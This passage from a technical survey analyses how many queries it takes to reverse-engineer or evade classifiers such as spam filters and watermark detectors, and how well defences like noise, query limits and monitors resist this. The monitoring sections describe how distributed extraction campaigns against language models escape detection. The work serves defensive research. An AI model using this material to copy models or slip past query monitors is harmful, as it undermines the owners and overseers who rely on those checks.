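Chen and colleagues prove that the number of queries still grows in proportion to n and log(1/ε), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Sending each query several times and taking the majority answer is less efficient. In simulations with 1,000 features and up to 100,000 queries, their method's errors were about ten times smaller than those of the repeating method at 1% noise and about a thousand times smaller at 20%. The simulated attacker knew the noise rate.

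Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that, at Amazon's rate of $0.0001 per query, extracting most linear classifiers cost $0.09 (900 queries) without any defence and $3.65 (36,500 queries) with the same defence, using random flips that did not depend on the input. The higher cost is still too little to deter an attacker. The 40-fold increase is much larger than the table's factor of 1.9 for 10% noise, so the defence's effect depends heavily on the flip rate and the attacker's method.

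Noise can also make evasion easier. If the filter draws new noise each time, a spammer can resend the same flagged message until it gets through, which takes ten attempts on average at a flip rate of 10%.

The owner can prevent this by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that repeating a message returns the same score. An adversary can still get new noise by changing a detail that hardly affects the score. To stop that, the owner has to give whole groups of similar inputs the same noise. The detector will then be wrong about some entire groups, and an honest sender whose newsletter falls into one will have every similar newsletter blocked.

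Fixed noise can mislead an adversary who concentrates on one part of the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that defences whose label flips depend on the input resist the known chosen-query attacks better than defences whose flips are independent of it. But input-dependent defences fail against passive learning, which trains a copy on inputs drawn without regard to earlier answers. For a linear rule with n weights and a disagreement rate of ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n/ε with passive learning, compared with n · log(1/ε) with chosen queries. For 128 weights and 1% disagreement, these formulas give 12,800 and 850, leaving out constants and smaller factors, so an adversary who must resort to passive learning needs about 15 times as many queries.

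### Randomised and ragged boundaries

Watermark designers have tried to make the boundary hard to follow. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski start from an attack in which the adversary takes a blank picture, gives a few of its features very large positive or negative values, and tries every combination of signs. An ordinary detector responds when the signs match those of the watermark, because the large values dominate the weighted sum. The adversary can work through the features this way, two or three at a time.

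The defence has the detector compute the match with the watermark on many random subsets of the features and report the median. The experiments used 500 subsets, each containing 1.25% of the features. Ten altered features then affect only about 12% of the subsets, so the median stays where it was. To affect more than half of the subsets, the adversary has to alter about 56 features, and guessing 56 signs correctly takes up to 2⁵⁶ attempts. The experiments roughly agree with this calculation. With ten correct signs the median stayed close to zero, with 32 it reached the edge of a false detection, and complete success took 64 to 128 correct signs.

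Venkatesan and Jakubowski conclude that the expected number of attempts is exponential in the number of features the adversary has to alter. This holds for an adversary who guesses signs a few at a time. If the adversary instead changes all the features together, nearly all the subsets shift together, and the median should then behave much like the ordinary weighted sum, whose boundary is nearly flat. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues criticise such defences in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, writing that attackers can average out the randomness of a randomised boundary and follow the outer envelope of a fractal one, and that intricate boundaries usually make the detector less accurate.

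Broken Arrows, which Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas designed for the second BOWS contest, combines several defences. In the version that Gesny and Giboulot tested, the detector takes 60,492 features from a public transform of the picture and secretly combines them into 128 numbers. This secret space contains 50 cones, and the detector flags any picture inside one of them. The program that embeds the watermark moves the picture into the nearest cone, as far from the cone's edge as possible. According to Craver, the designers also made the boundary ragged to hinder the growth of noise snakes, and closed off the detection region so that severely distorted pictures would no longer be flagged.

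The additional cones increase the chance of a false alarm up to 50-fold, so each has to be narrower. Gesny and Giboulot's formula gives a half-angle of about 65 degrees for a single cone with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and 62 degrees for each of 50 cones with the same overall rate, which is a modest loss of robustness. But an attacker with 2,000 queries had to damage the pictures far more to defeat Broken Arrows than to defeat the neural detectors, probably more because the boundary is far from the marked picture than because it is ragged. Broken Arrows did worse than the neural detectors against some attacks that never query the detector and allow more damage to the picture.

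The design did not hide everything either. Craver's team cropped a marked picture to its leftmost 40 pixels, and the detector still found the mark. When they filled the empty part with slight noise, the detector no longer found it. Noise adds nothing to the match on average but makes the picture's features larger overall, so the detector must have been dividing the match by their total size. From such experiments, the team correctly guessed much of the algorithm, including the type of transform.

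El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, calculate how much accuracy a designer has to give up for a given amount of resistance. A watermark detector is most accurate when its statistical model of pictures is as faithful as possible. A detector with a deliberately wrong model makes more errors, but an attacker also learns less about the watermark from its answers. They measure how much the attacker can learn by Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a secret from a given number of noisy measurements. If the Fisher information is halved, an attacker needs twice as many measurements for the same precision.

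The table applies this to their example. With n features, the chance of error is at most e^(−nβ), so the error exponent β measures accuracy. The last column shows how many more features would restore the original limit on the chance of error.

| Model parameter | Error exponent | Fisher information | Measurements needed | Extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (faithful) | 0.00699 | 3,183 | 1 × | None |
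| 0.68 | 0.00693 | 1,204 | 2.6 × | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.00658 | 411 | 7.7 × | 6.2% |

This is a far better trade-off than random flips, though the result comes from a calculation and not from attacks on real detectors. The calculation also assumes an attacker who estimates one feature of the watermark at a time, and the factor stays the same however many features there are. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) notes that, for a wide class of detectors, the number of queries needed to estimate a watermark is generally linear in the size of the signal.

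### Random dot watermarking

Craver proposed random dot watermarking to replace this linear growth with exponential growth. An ordinary correlation detector flags almost half of all directions in feature space, whereas his flags a huge number of very small regions, or dots, which a pseudorandom generator scatters over all directions. To mark a picture, the owner moves it into a nearby dot. The dots have to be large enough for the mark to survive ordinary damage, numerous enough that most pictures lie near one, and small enough that an unmarked picture rarely falls into one.

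Suppose the detector uses 128 features and nearly every picture should lie within 60 degrees of the centre of some dot. A random direction has about an 8 in 10 billion chance of being that close to a given centre, so the detector needs about 5 billion dots. For the total false-alarm rate to be one in a million, each dot can extend only about 50 degrees from its centre.

An adversary using random inputs would need more than 5 × 10¹⁵ queries to reach all 5 billion dots, because only one input in a million falls into a dot. Guessing a 53-bit key takes about as many tries on average. Craver claims that adding features increases the number of queries exponentially.

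But the owner of a marked picture already has an input inside a dot. That dot is an ordinary cone, so removing the mark from this one picture takes at most about 2,560 queries. Craver argues that the position of one dot is statistically independent of the others, so the attack "does not yield any useful information for attacking any other image". The exponential claim covers the detector as a whole, so it applies to someone who wants a program that removes the mark from any picture. A pirate with one film to clean doesn't need to know the other dots, and the number of queries needed for each picture remains linear in the number of features.

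The dots also add computation for the owner. Unless they are arranged to allow a quick search, the detector has to compare every picture with billions of patterns.

### Limiting the number of queries

Rationing queries makes an attack take longer but doesn't change how many queries it needs. According to *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009), the second BOWS contest at first allowed 30 detector calls a day from each internet address, then lifted the limit to permit attacks that need many queries. At 30 a day, the 2,286 queries for 128 weights would take about 76 days from one address but only a day from 77. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a report by Anthropic of an attempt to copy its language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. With a limit of 30 queries a day each,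 that many accounts could send 720,000 queries a day.

Limiting queries works better for passwords than for detectors because a login system can count failures. An honest user rarely mistypes a password ten times in a row, so the system can lock the account after ten wrong guesses. A detector has no failed attempts to count, since "flagged" and "not flagged" are both normal answers. The limit therefore has to apply to all queries, and a busy honest customer will reach it before a patient adversary does.

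A service can also require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle for each query, as *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes. If every puzzle took one second, the 2,286 queries would take 38 minutes longer. Puzzles of equal difficulty therefore do little against an attack that needs so few queries. Calibration matters because it can give suspicious customers harder puzzles than ordinary ones.

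### Monitoring the queries

To pick out suspicious customers, the owner needs a monitor, a second detector that examines the queries. Tondi and colleagues describe two for watermarks. One counts queries close to the boundary, where ordinary pictures rarely land but an adversary who keeps halving an interval sends most queries. The other looks for queries that lie on a straight line. A half-and-half blend of two unrelated pictures lies on the line between them and has a correlation of about 0.71 with each, while two unrelated pictures with 128 features typically have a correlation below 0.1. In experiments with synthetic signals and real images, the second monitor detected attacks even when only a few queries in a batch lay on a line. After an alarm, the owner can ban the user or switch to a more complicated boundary.

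These tests assume that honest queries are unrelated, which is not always true. Monitors for neural networks, known as stateful defences because they keep a record of earlier queries, have the same weakness. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) summarises three of them. The first compares each account's queries with each other, the second (Blacklight) compares short fingerprints of all queries, and the third counts how many of an account's queries lie near the boundary. The first two can mistake a series of stills from a security camera for an attack, because consecutive stills are nearly identical. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate that a general class of such monitors can reach at a given false-alarm rate. Adaptive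 adversaries have defeated several published monitors, including Blacklight.

Monitors against extraction look for unusual traffic instead of near-duplicate queries. One mentioned in the 2022 framework tests whether the distances between queries follow the pattern of honest traffic. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out that such monitors have access only to the queries, not to the adversary's training procedure or the resulting copy of the model.

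Khilar evaluated several monitors on a million real messages to a chatbot. The simulated adversary tried to copy a language model, spreading the queries over 50 accounts that were each no busier than an average user. The monitors had to flag weeks with a campaign while flagging no more than 1% of weeks without one. The first row of the table shows Khilar's own test, which looks for groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic together.

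| Monitor | Maths questions | Programming tasks | Broad mixture of tasks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group test | 93% | 62% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Shift in the total traffic | 71% | 46% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Statistical comparison with past traffic (MMD) | 60% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Separate test of each account | At most 1% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

Khilar then finalized the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught undisguised campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. A variant caught partly disguised campaigns in 50–96% of weeks, but no monitor caught the campaigns designed to be hardest to detect. The campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the copy at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did.

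These rates are probably too favourable for a large service. The 50 accounts made up 14–50% of those under observation, and when the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. Groups of three or ten honest accounts that were only running a standard maths test on the model also set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. The rates come from language models, so they do not carry over to a spam filter, whose users send different traffic.

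Khilar's theory gives a rough idea of how many times more queries an adversary needs when there is a monitor. An adversary who must resemble honest users can send useful queries only slightly more often than they do. In the chat data, 1.48% of ordinary queries were of the useful kind. At that rate, an adversary sending 19,680 queries over twelve weeks could include about 291 useful ones, and could add about 51 more before a test applied to the right accounts would be expected to detect the excess. The adversary would therefore send about 58 queries for every useful one.

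### What monitoring can't guarantee

A proof that a monitor stops every efficient adversary, known or unknown, would be more satisfying. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether such a proof is possible. He calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversaries and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

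One of his results is that the security of a complete and sound defence can rest on the assumption that the model is hard to learn from ordinary random examples, because an adversary confined to honest-looking queries learns little more than it would from those examples. This is little help for a linear detector, which is easy to learn from random examples. Even a perfect monitor would only raise the number of queries from about 850 to about 12,800.

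His main theorem shows that if a model can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, no efficient observational defence for it can be both sound and complete in even a basic sense, provided that a problem called learning parity with noise is sufficiently hard. In this problem, the solver sees random n-bit strings and must find a secret subset of the n positions. Each string is labelled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are false. Slightly more than n strings would usually be enough to find the subset if every label were correct, but nobody knows a fast method that works when some are false. The theorem assumes that even subexponential-time algorithms fail.

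The proof uses an attack based on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The adversary sends queries that look random to any efficient observer but contain a hidden structure, which the adversary uses to extract the model from the answers. Telling these queries apart from honest ones would amount to solving the parity problem. The adversary can also choose all the queries in advance, so slow answers would not help the defender.

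The theorem rests on an unproven assumption, though so does most of cryptography. It applies to defences that watch queries, not to those that add noise or hide scores. It also describes only general growth rates, so it does not give the number of queries that a covert attack on a particular detector would take. A monitor may still catch every adversary who doesn't attack covertly.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the detector with 128 weights. Suppose its features are yes-or-no, its weights are equal, and it flags an input when at least half the features are present. An equivalent decision tree has to check at least 64 features before it can be sure of any answer, so it needs at least 2⁶⁴ leaves. The theorem rules out a monitor that protects every kind of model, but not one designed for linear rules.

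### Multiplying the count and changing its growth

Most of these defences multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor that barely depends on the number of features. The exceptions change how the number of queries grows with the number of features, but only for some attacks or some goals.

| Defence | Effect on the number of queries | Cost to honest users or the owner |
|---|---|---|
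| Labels instead of scores | Multiplies it by about 18 at a tolerance of 0.01 | No confidence values |
| 10% independent noise | Multiplies the minimum by 1.9 | One answer in ten is wrong |
| Deliberately wrong picture model | Multiplies it by 7.7 in the example | 6% more features for the same accuracy |
| Monitor that forces adversaries to blend in | Multiplies it by about 58 in the chat data | False alarms |
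| Perfect monitor | Changes growth from n · log(1/ε) to n/ε | Unknown, as nobody has built one |
| Daily limit or puzzles | None, but the attack takes longer or costs more | Delays |
| Median over random subsets | Exponential growth against sign guessing | More computation, possibly less accuracy |
| Random dots | Exponential growth for the whole detector, linear for one picture | Search among billions of dots |

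A detector that computed a pseudorandom function would be protected from copying but useless as a filter. Restricting a detector to yes-or-no features makes the number of queries grow exponentially only if the adversary can't find a flagged input to start from.

The factors come from different detectors and attacks, so an owner can't assume they multiply. If they did, the first four would raise the number of queries for the detector with 128 weights from 129 to about 1.9 million, which is about as many attempts as it takes on average to guess a 22-bit key.

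## Why detectors have no standard counterpart to guessing entropy

A key's strength in bits follows from how its owner generated it. Rating a defended detector as about as strong as a 22-bit key requires a series of assumptions about the attack, and no convention settles what these should be. Researchers do not seem to have established a measure that would settle them, under the name "reversing entropy" or any other. The closest is the entropy of decision boundaries, which *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* uses to derive a minimum number of queries for evasion. The paper's security guarantees cover two classical learning algorithms on two synthetic tasks, which leaves out nearly every detector in use.

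Guessing entropy works for keys because the evaluator knows the probability of every candidate, the attacker can try the candidates in order, and each attempt shows only whether the guess is right. All three conditions are problematic for detectors.

### Where a detector's secret comes from

A sound random generator gives every key a known probability. Hardware designers have extended the idea to secrets that nobody chose, such as those in a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny accidental differences between chips. *Design and Analysis of Stability-Guaranteed PUFs* (2017) proposes measuring such a circuit's security by the number of guesses an impersonator would need to answer every challenge correctly. This can work because these differences are random, and a manufacturer can study their statistics over many chips.

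A spam filter learns its weights from mail, and a person chooses its features. Someone with similar mail and the same training program would get similar weights, but nobody can say how probable a particular set of weights is to an outsider. It is even harder to assign a probability to the choice of algorithm. Craver's team identified a watermark detector's features in dozens of queries because they knew which designs were common. Bonneau could estimate password frequencies from data on 69 million users, but there is no comparable collection of detectors.

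Watermark detectors are a partial exception, since a random generator usually produces their secret pattern. The evaluator then knows how likely each possible pattern is, but still not how likely each possible algorithm is.

One workaround is to assume probabilities. *Improved Metrics for Obfuscated Chips* considers chips with several hidden elements, where the evaluator knows how probable each element's setting is but not how the settings are correlated. It assumes the joint distribution with the highest entropy. Suppose a chip has two hidden switches, each of which is off with probability 0.9. Entropy is highest if they are independent, so the four combinations have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and an attacker needs 1.3 attempts on average. If the two switches always have the same setting, the attacker needs only 1.1. The assumption yields the largest average that fits the known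 probabilities, but an owner who wants to be safe needs the smallest.

### Copies that are nearly right

The possible values of real-valued weights cannot be listed, but rounding each of 128 weights to 32 bits gives a list of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations. The length of that list is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because a great many combinations close to the right one would serve the adversary just as well.

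Bas and Furon illustrate this in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (2012) with a watermark that hides a bit by rounding a number to one of two interleaved grids. The secret key shifts the grids. An adversary can read the hidden bit with any shift that differs from the true one by at most a quarter of the grid's step, and a random shift is that close half the time. The key's effective length is therefore one bit, whether its owner stores it with 10 digits or 100.

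In the theory of information leakage, a gain function can count near misses as successes by assigning a reward to each pair of guess and secret. *Self-Defense*, a 2024 paper on hiding which websites people visit, uses gain functions to represent the aims of adversaries who want to learn only some property of a secret, such as whether a user is close to a hospital. For a detector, the gain could be 1 for any copy within the tolerance ε and 0 for any other. The evaluator still has to choose ε and the probabilities of the candidates.

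Suppose the detector with 128 weights has a threshold of zero and all directions of its weight vector are equally likely. A random direction then has a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁴⁹ of lying within 0.01 of the true one, so an adversary who could only guess and check directions would need about 2⁸⁴⁹ attempts. By that standard the detector is far stronger than a 128-bit key, although 2,286 labels are enough to recover it.

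### Questions that rule out many candidates

The gap between 2⁸⁴⁹ and 2,286 comes from the kind of question the adversary can ask. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes guessing entropy as the expected number of questions of the form "is the secret equal to a?". A single query to a detector can rule out half the candidates. *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* (2020) compares entropy to the number of queries in a binary search, and guesswork (another name for guessing entropy) to the number in a linear search, which checks candidates one by one. So 849 bits correspond to 2⁸⁴⁹ guesses but only about 849 well-chosen label queries, close to the minimum of 844 from a slightly looser estimate.

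Guessing entropy does have a conditional version, which allows for what the attacker has learned before starting to guess. If B stands for the observations and A for the secret, then

G(A | B) = Σ p(b) · G(A | B = b),

where the sum runs over everything the attacker might have observed. For a threshold with 128 possible positions, three halving queries leave 16 candidates, so the attacker needs 8.5 further guesses on average. This formula gives the value of a particular set of answers. It doesn't tell the attacker which queries to send, and most of the skill in attacking a detector lies in choosing each query in the light of earlier answers.

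### Entropy of the weights and VC dimension

The entropy of the weights cannot replace guessing entropy, although it needs no model of the attack. When the adversary sees only yes-or-no answers, this entropy sets a minimum for the average number of queries needed to find the weights exactly, but no maximum. In the linear detector that hides a key in 128 weights of +1 or −1, the weights have an entropy of 128 bits whether the inputs can be any numbers or only zeros and ones, but the number of queries needed differs enormously between the two cases.

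Learning theorists more often describe a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family's classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear rules with two features can label three points in all eight ways if the points form a triangle. They can't label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules with 128 features have a VC dimension of 129.

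VC dimension predicts how many random examples are enough to train a good copy. For a fixed confidence, the number grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the allowed rate of disagreement. This is useful for analysing an adversary who can only watch labelled mail go by, but VC dimension is a poor guide to how many chosen queries an adversary needs. For example, the family of thresholds and the family of key checks both have a VC dimension of 1. Each family can label any one input either way, but no threshold can flag the smaller of two inputs and pass the larger, and no key check can accept two keys.

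| Measure | Threshold with 2¹²⁸ positions | 128-bit key check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Extended teaching dimension | 2 | 2¹²⁸ − 1 |
| Queries needed in the worst case | 128 | 2¹²⁸ − 1 |

### Teaching dimension and polynomial learnability

Of the measures in the table, only the extended teaching dimension separates the two secrets correctly, because its definition depends on which inputs the adversary may submit. However, it describes the worst case in a family of rules. The family of linear rules on 128 yes-or-no features includes every 128-bit key check, so its extended teaching dimension is at least 2¹²⁸ − 1. A provider whose linear filter flags a third of all mail would get the same figure, even though an adversary could easily find a flagged message to start from. Narrowing the family would give a more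 sensible figure, but that figure would depend on how the evaluator narrowed it. With continuous weights, identifying the rule exactly from labels may take infinitely many queries, so the evaluator also has to add a tolerance that isn't in the definition.

Polynomial learnability, on which Lowd and Meek based their ACRE criterion, avoids some of these choices because it depends only on how the number of queries grows. It sorts families of detectors into learnable and not learnable, but gives no number for a particular detector. The classification can even be misleading at a fixed size. With n = 128 features, a polynomial method that takes n⁵ queries needs about 34 billion, while an exponential method that takes 2^(n/16) queries needs 256. These counts are much more useful than the classification to someone deciding whether a detector with 128 features will last until next year.

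### Entropy and Fisher information in watermarking

Watermarking researchers have come closest to a standard measure, probably because their detectors have an actual secret key. According to Bas and Furon, researchers typically used the key's entropy or its equivocation, which is the entropy left after an adversary has observed a number of marked pictures. They cite 2005 work by Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, and by Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González.

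Equivocation shows how fast observations reduce the uncertainty about a key, but it depends only on the key and on how the owner embeds the mark. Bas and Furon object that it leaves out the detector. If two detectors read the same marked pictures and one tolerates a much less accurate key, that detector is easier to break, but the equivocation is the same for both.

Fisher information, which El Choubassi and Moulin used to compare watermark detectors, works well for comparing two versions of a design because it gives the factor by which one version raises the number of measurements an adversary needs. To turn this factor into a number of queries, the evaluator has to specify how precise the estimate must be and how many queries each measurement takes. A more tolerant detector allows a less precise estimate, so the problem that Bas and Furon point out applies here too.

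### Effective key length

Bas and Furon's own measure counts every key that works. Suppose the owner has marked a large number of pictures with the key k. Another key is equivalent to k if it detects the mark in at least a chosen share of them, for example 95%. If P is the probability that an adversary's key is equivalent to the true one, the effective key length is

ℓ = −log₂ P.

When all keys are equally likely and only the exact key works, this is the key's length in bits. When half of all keys work, as in the two-grid example, it is 1 bit.

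For a detector that flags pictures in a cone around a secret direction, the equivalent keys are the directions within some angle θ of the true one. Bas and Furon studied detectors with a double cone, which also respond to the opposite direction, so P is twice the share of directions within θ. In 128 dimensions, about 8 directions in 10 billion lie within 60 degrees of a given one, so P is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the effective key length is 29 bits. Smaller angles give a much longer effective key length.

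| Largest angle at which a key still works | Effective key length in 128 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 60° | 29 bits |
| 45° | 67 bits |
| 30° | 131 bits |

To find θ for an actual scheme, Bas and Furon generated marked pictures and measured how far they could tilt the key from its true direction before the detector missed more than 5% of the marks. With 128 dimensions and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the effective key length exceeded 100 bits when the watermark was weak enough. A stronger watermark pushes the pictures deeper into the cone, so a less accurate key still works. In the extreme case where all the pictures lie on the cone's axis, a random key works as often as a random picture causes a false alarm, and the length falls to about 13 bits.

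A designer can sometimes improve robustness and effective key length together. Bas and Furon compared two ways of moving a picture into the cone. The one that better withstood random noise also had the longer effective key, because it left the pictures further from the cone's axis.

They also applied the measure to the Broken Arrows detector as used in the second BOWS contest, with 30 double cones in a 256-dimensional secret space. Using 10,000 marked pictures, they estimated about 35 bits for each cone, or more than 1,050 bits in total, because a random key would have to get all 30 right. But the program generated the whole secret from a 128-bit seed, which an adversary could have guessed instead. They therefore put the effective key length at 128 bits, which was still enough to rule out an exhaustive search during the contest.

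That result depends on the adversary having seen no marked pictures. The features of marked pictures vary more along the secret direction than along others, so an adversary who has some can use the direction of greatest variation as a guess. Bas and Furon simulated this with up to 14 pictures and reported a "tremendous reduction" in the key length. An effective key length is therefore incomplete without the number of marked pictures the adversary has seen.

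Effective key length has a more basic limitation as a guide to how many queries an attack needs. It is based on an attack in which the adversary submits candidate keys and an all-knowing judge answers only whether each one works, which recreates the right-or-wrong test that guessing entropy needs. A real detector accepts pictures and reveals which side of the boundary each one is on. With 128 features and one marked picture to start from, an adversary can use these answers to recover the axis of a cone in about 2,560 queries, whether the effective key length is 29 bits or 131.

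### The security ratio

More recently, Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, proposed measuring security by the number of marked images an adversary needs. They study image generators that turn a list of random numbers, called a seed, into a picture. The owner hides a user's identity in the seed, and a reader later reconstructs the seed from the picture. The adversary wants to make pictures that seem to come from another user. If the seed has length L, a scheme has a security ratio of η when the adversary needs ηL marked images to estimate the key well enough to do better than random guessing.

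Two schemes, Gaussian-Shading and PRC, have a ratio of 1/L because the adversary needs only one image. Both encrypt the user's identity but store the encrypted bits in the signs of the seed's numbers, where anyone who reconstructs the seed can read them. The adversary can copy those bits into a new seed without decrypting them. So a scheme can use sound cryptography with a long key and still have the lowest possible security ratio.

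For a scheme of their own, Gesny and Giboulot derive the ratio

η = ((1 − √α · σ) / (1 − σ))²,

where α is the length of the hidden bit string divided by L, and σ is the standard deviation of the marked numbers. Unmarked numbers have a standard deviation of 1. If α is ¼ and σ is 0.6, for example, η is about 3.1. One of the generators they tested has seeds of 8,192 numbers, so the adversary would need about 25,000 images. As σ approaches 1, marked and unmarked numbers vary equally and the ratio becomes infinite.

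This formula assumes that the adversary uses principal component analysis to look for directions in which the data vary unusually. The definition always refers to a particular estimator, and Gesny and Giboulot call an infinite ratio "perfectly secure" only against that estimator. An adversary who examined the shape of the distribution rather than its variance might still learn the key. Guessing entropy avoids this limitation because it assumes the best possible order of guesses.

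A second paper, *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026), revises the definition for watermarks that a neural network adds to finished pictures. Under the revised definition, a scheme is secure for N images if seeing them doesn't raise the adversary's average chance of a successful forgery above that of random guessing. Current neural watermark readers end in a linear step that turns L numbers into a message. Even if an owner kept this step secret, an adversary with the rest of the system could mark L + 1 images with known messages and solve for the step's weights, as with a linear detector that returns scores.

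Gesny and Giboulot leave out attacks that alter a picture until the network misclassifies it, because they regard these as a separate problem. A detector could therefore have an infinite security ratio and still be easy to evade.

### The difficulty of inventing an attack

None of these measures includes the effort of devising an attack. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks why one can hide a key but not an algorithm, when a computer stores both as strings of bits. He answers that encrypted data only have to be secret, whereas a disguised program also has to keep running as before, and its behaviour can reveal the algorithm. He accepts that attackers will usually find out how a system works, but they must still devise an attack, and he proposes to measure how hard that is.

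Pavlovic's logical complexity counts the steps needed to derive an attack from a description of the system, whereas computational complexity counts the steps the attack takes to run. To define the logical distance from a system S to an attack A, he considers the shortest programs that take the code of S as input and produce the code of A. The distance is the running time of the fastest of these programs. A system is logically secure if this distance is large for every attack. The restriction to the shortest programs is meant to exclude a program that already contains the attack and prints it.

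Pavlovic illustrates the idea with a system that anyone could break quickly, but only by a method that would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. The attack might take little computing time, but nobody has found the proof in decades of trying, even with a million-dollar prize for settling the conjecture. He suggests that such a system could safely protect a bank account containing a million dollars.

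Logical complexity reflects the expertise that Craver's team used better than a query count does. But no general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the logical distance for an actual detector. Pavlovic acknowledges that a slightly longer program may run much faster, which makes his simplified definition unstable, and he leaves further details to future work. Logical complexity also depends on what attackers already know. Deriving an attack on linear spam filters took real work before Lowd and Meek published theirs in 2005, but takes almost none now.

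### Curves of accuracy against queries

People who extract large classifiers usually avoid theory and plot how closely a copy agrees with the original after a given number of queries. These curves require no assumed probabilities, include near-copies automatically, and resemble Bonneau's curves for passwords.

The resemblance is partly superficial. Bonneau's curves assume an attacker who tries passwords in the best possible order, so no attacker with the same knowledge could do better. A copying curve shows how one attack program performs with one set of pictures, and a better program could raise the curve even if the detector being copied stayed the same. For most detectors, nobody knows how to calculate what an ideal attacker would do.

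### Software obfuscation

Software developers face a similar problem when they try to protect programs by obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. In 1997 Collberg and colleagues proposed four criteria that people still use: potency (how much the rewriting confuses a human reader), resilience (how well it resists automatic tools), cost, and stealth. In *Software Protection Evaluation* (2017), De Sutter adds the questions that these criteria leave open. For potency, he asks what the attacker's task is, how to compute the confusion, and who the attacker is. For resilience, he asks who operates the tools and whether to include tools that don't exist yet. An evaluator of a detector has to answer nearly the same questions.

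Almost thirty years after Collberg's proposal, *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no generally accepted way to evaluate software protection, or even agreement on which aspects matter. Developers often use measures such as the number of lines of code or branches. According to a 2025 preprint of the same study, software engineers introduced these measures to estimate how hard a program is to maintain, and earlier research had never related them to an attacker's tasks.

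Regano and colleagues tested this by asking 152 master's students to understand three small C programs. Two obfuscation techniques protected the programs, either separately or together. One scrambled the order in which the code seems to run, and the other also disguised the variable that controls the order. Using both together cut the odds of success by a factor of more than five compared with the weaker technique alone, and by almost three compared with the stronger. Yet students who succeeded took only about six minutes (14%) longer, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

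An evaluator would call the combined protection strong if they measured success, but weak if they measured time. The time figure leaves out everyone who failed, so it probably understates the effect. The number of lines was just as inconsistent a predictor. An extra thousand lines cut the odds of success by a factor of about 24 but had no significant effect on the time that successful students took.

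These figures apply to students with access to the source code, not to professional attackers working on commercial software. Regano and colleagues also expect attackers to rely increasingly on AI tools, and human reading times may be a poor guide to the effort those attacks require. Obfuscation differs from hiding a detector because the attacker already has the code and can study it without sending queries. But in both cases the effort depends on the attacker's task and method, which the designer doesn't control, so the properties of the protected object alone can't determine it.

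### Computing a number under fixed assumptions

One could argue that evaluators should state their assumptions and calculate, since guessing entropy depends on assumptions too. If an evaluator fixes the family of detectors, the probability of each, the form of the answers, the permitted inputs and the tolerance, then the average number of queries that the best possible attack needs is well defined. That number would be a reasonable measure of how hard the detector is to reverse-engineer.

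The difficulty of reverse-engineering a detector can be measured in principle, and for linear boundaries the calculation is nearly complete. But the best attack on a detector is usually unknown, whereas Massey showed that the best way to guess a key is in order of decreasing probability. Even for a linear detector with 128 weights, queried for labels to a tolerance of 0.01, the number of queries the best attack needs is known only to lie between 844 and 2,286. For deep neural networks, attacks keep improving, and no known lower bound is comparably close to the number of queries they use.

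The number also varies enormously with the assumptions, as the table shows for detectors with 128 weights. The last column gives the length of a random key that would take about as many guesses on average.

| Adversary's goal | Answer | Permitted inputs | Queries | Comparable key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with 11 times the smallest change | Label | Any numbers | About 7 on average | 4 bits |
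| Weights and threshold | Score | Any numbers | 129 | 8 bits |
| Weights to within 0.01, threshold zero | Label | Any numbers | 2,286 | 12 bits |
| Weights to within 0.0001, threshold zero | Label | Any numbers | 3,175 | 13 bits |
| Weights of +1 or −1 that encode a key | Label | Any numbers | 128 | 8 bits |
| Weights of +1 or −1 that encode a key | Label | Only 0 and 1 | About 2¹²⁷ on average | 128 bits |

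Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter raises the number of queries by only 39%, but restricting the inputs of the detector in the last two rows to zeros and ones multiplies the number of queries by about 10³⁶. An owner who is free to choose the assumptions can therefore describe a detector with 128 weights as equivalent to a key of anywhere from 4 to 128 bits.

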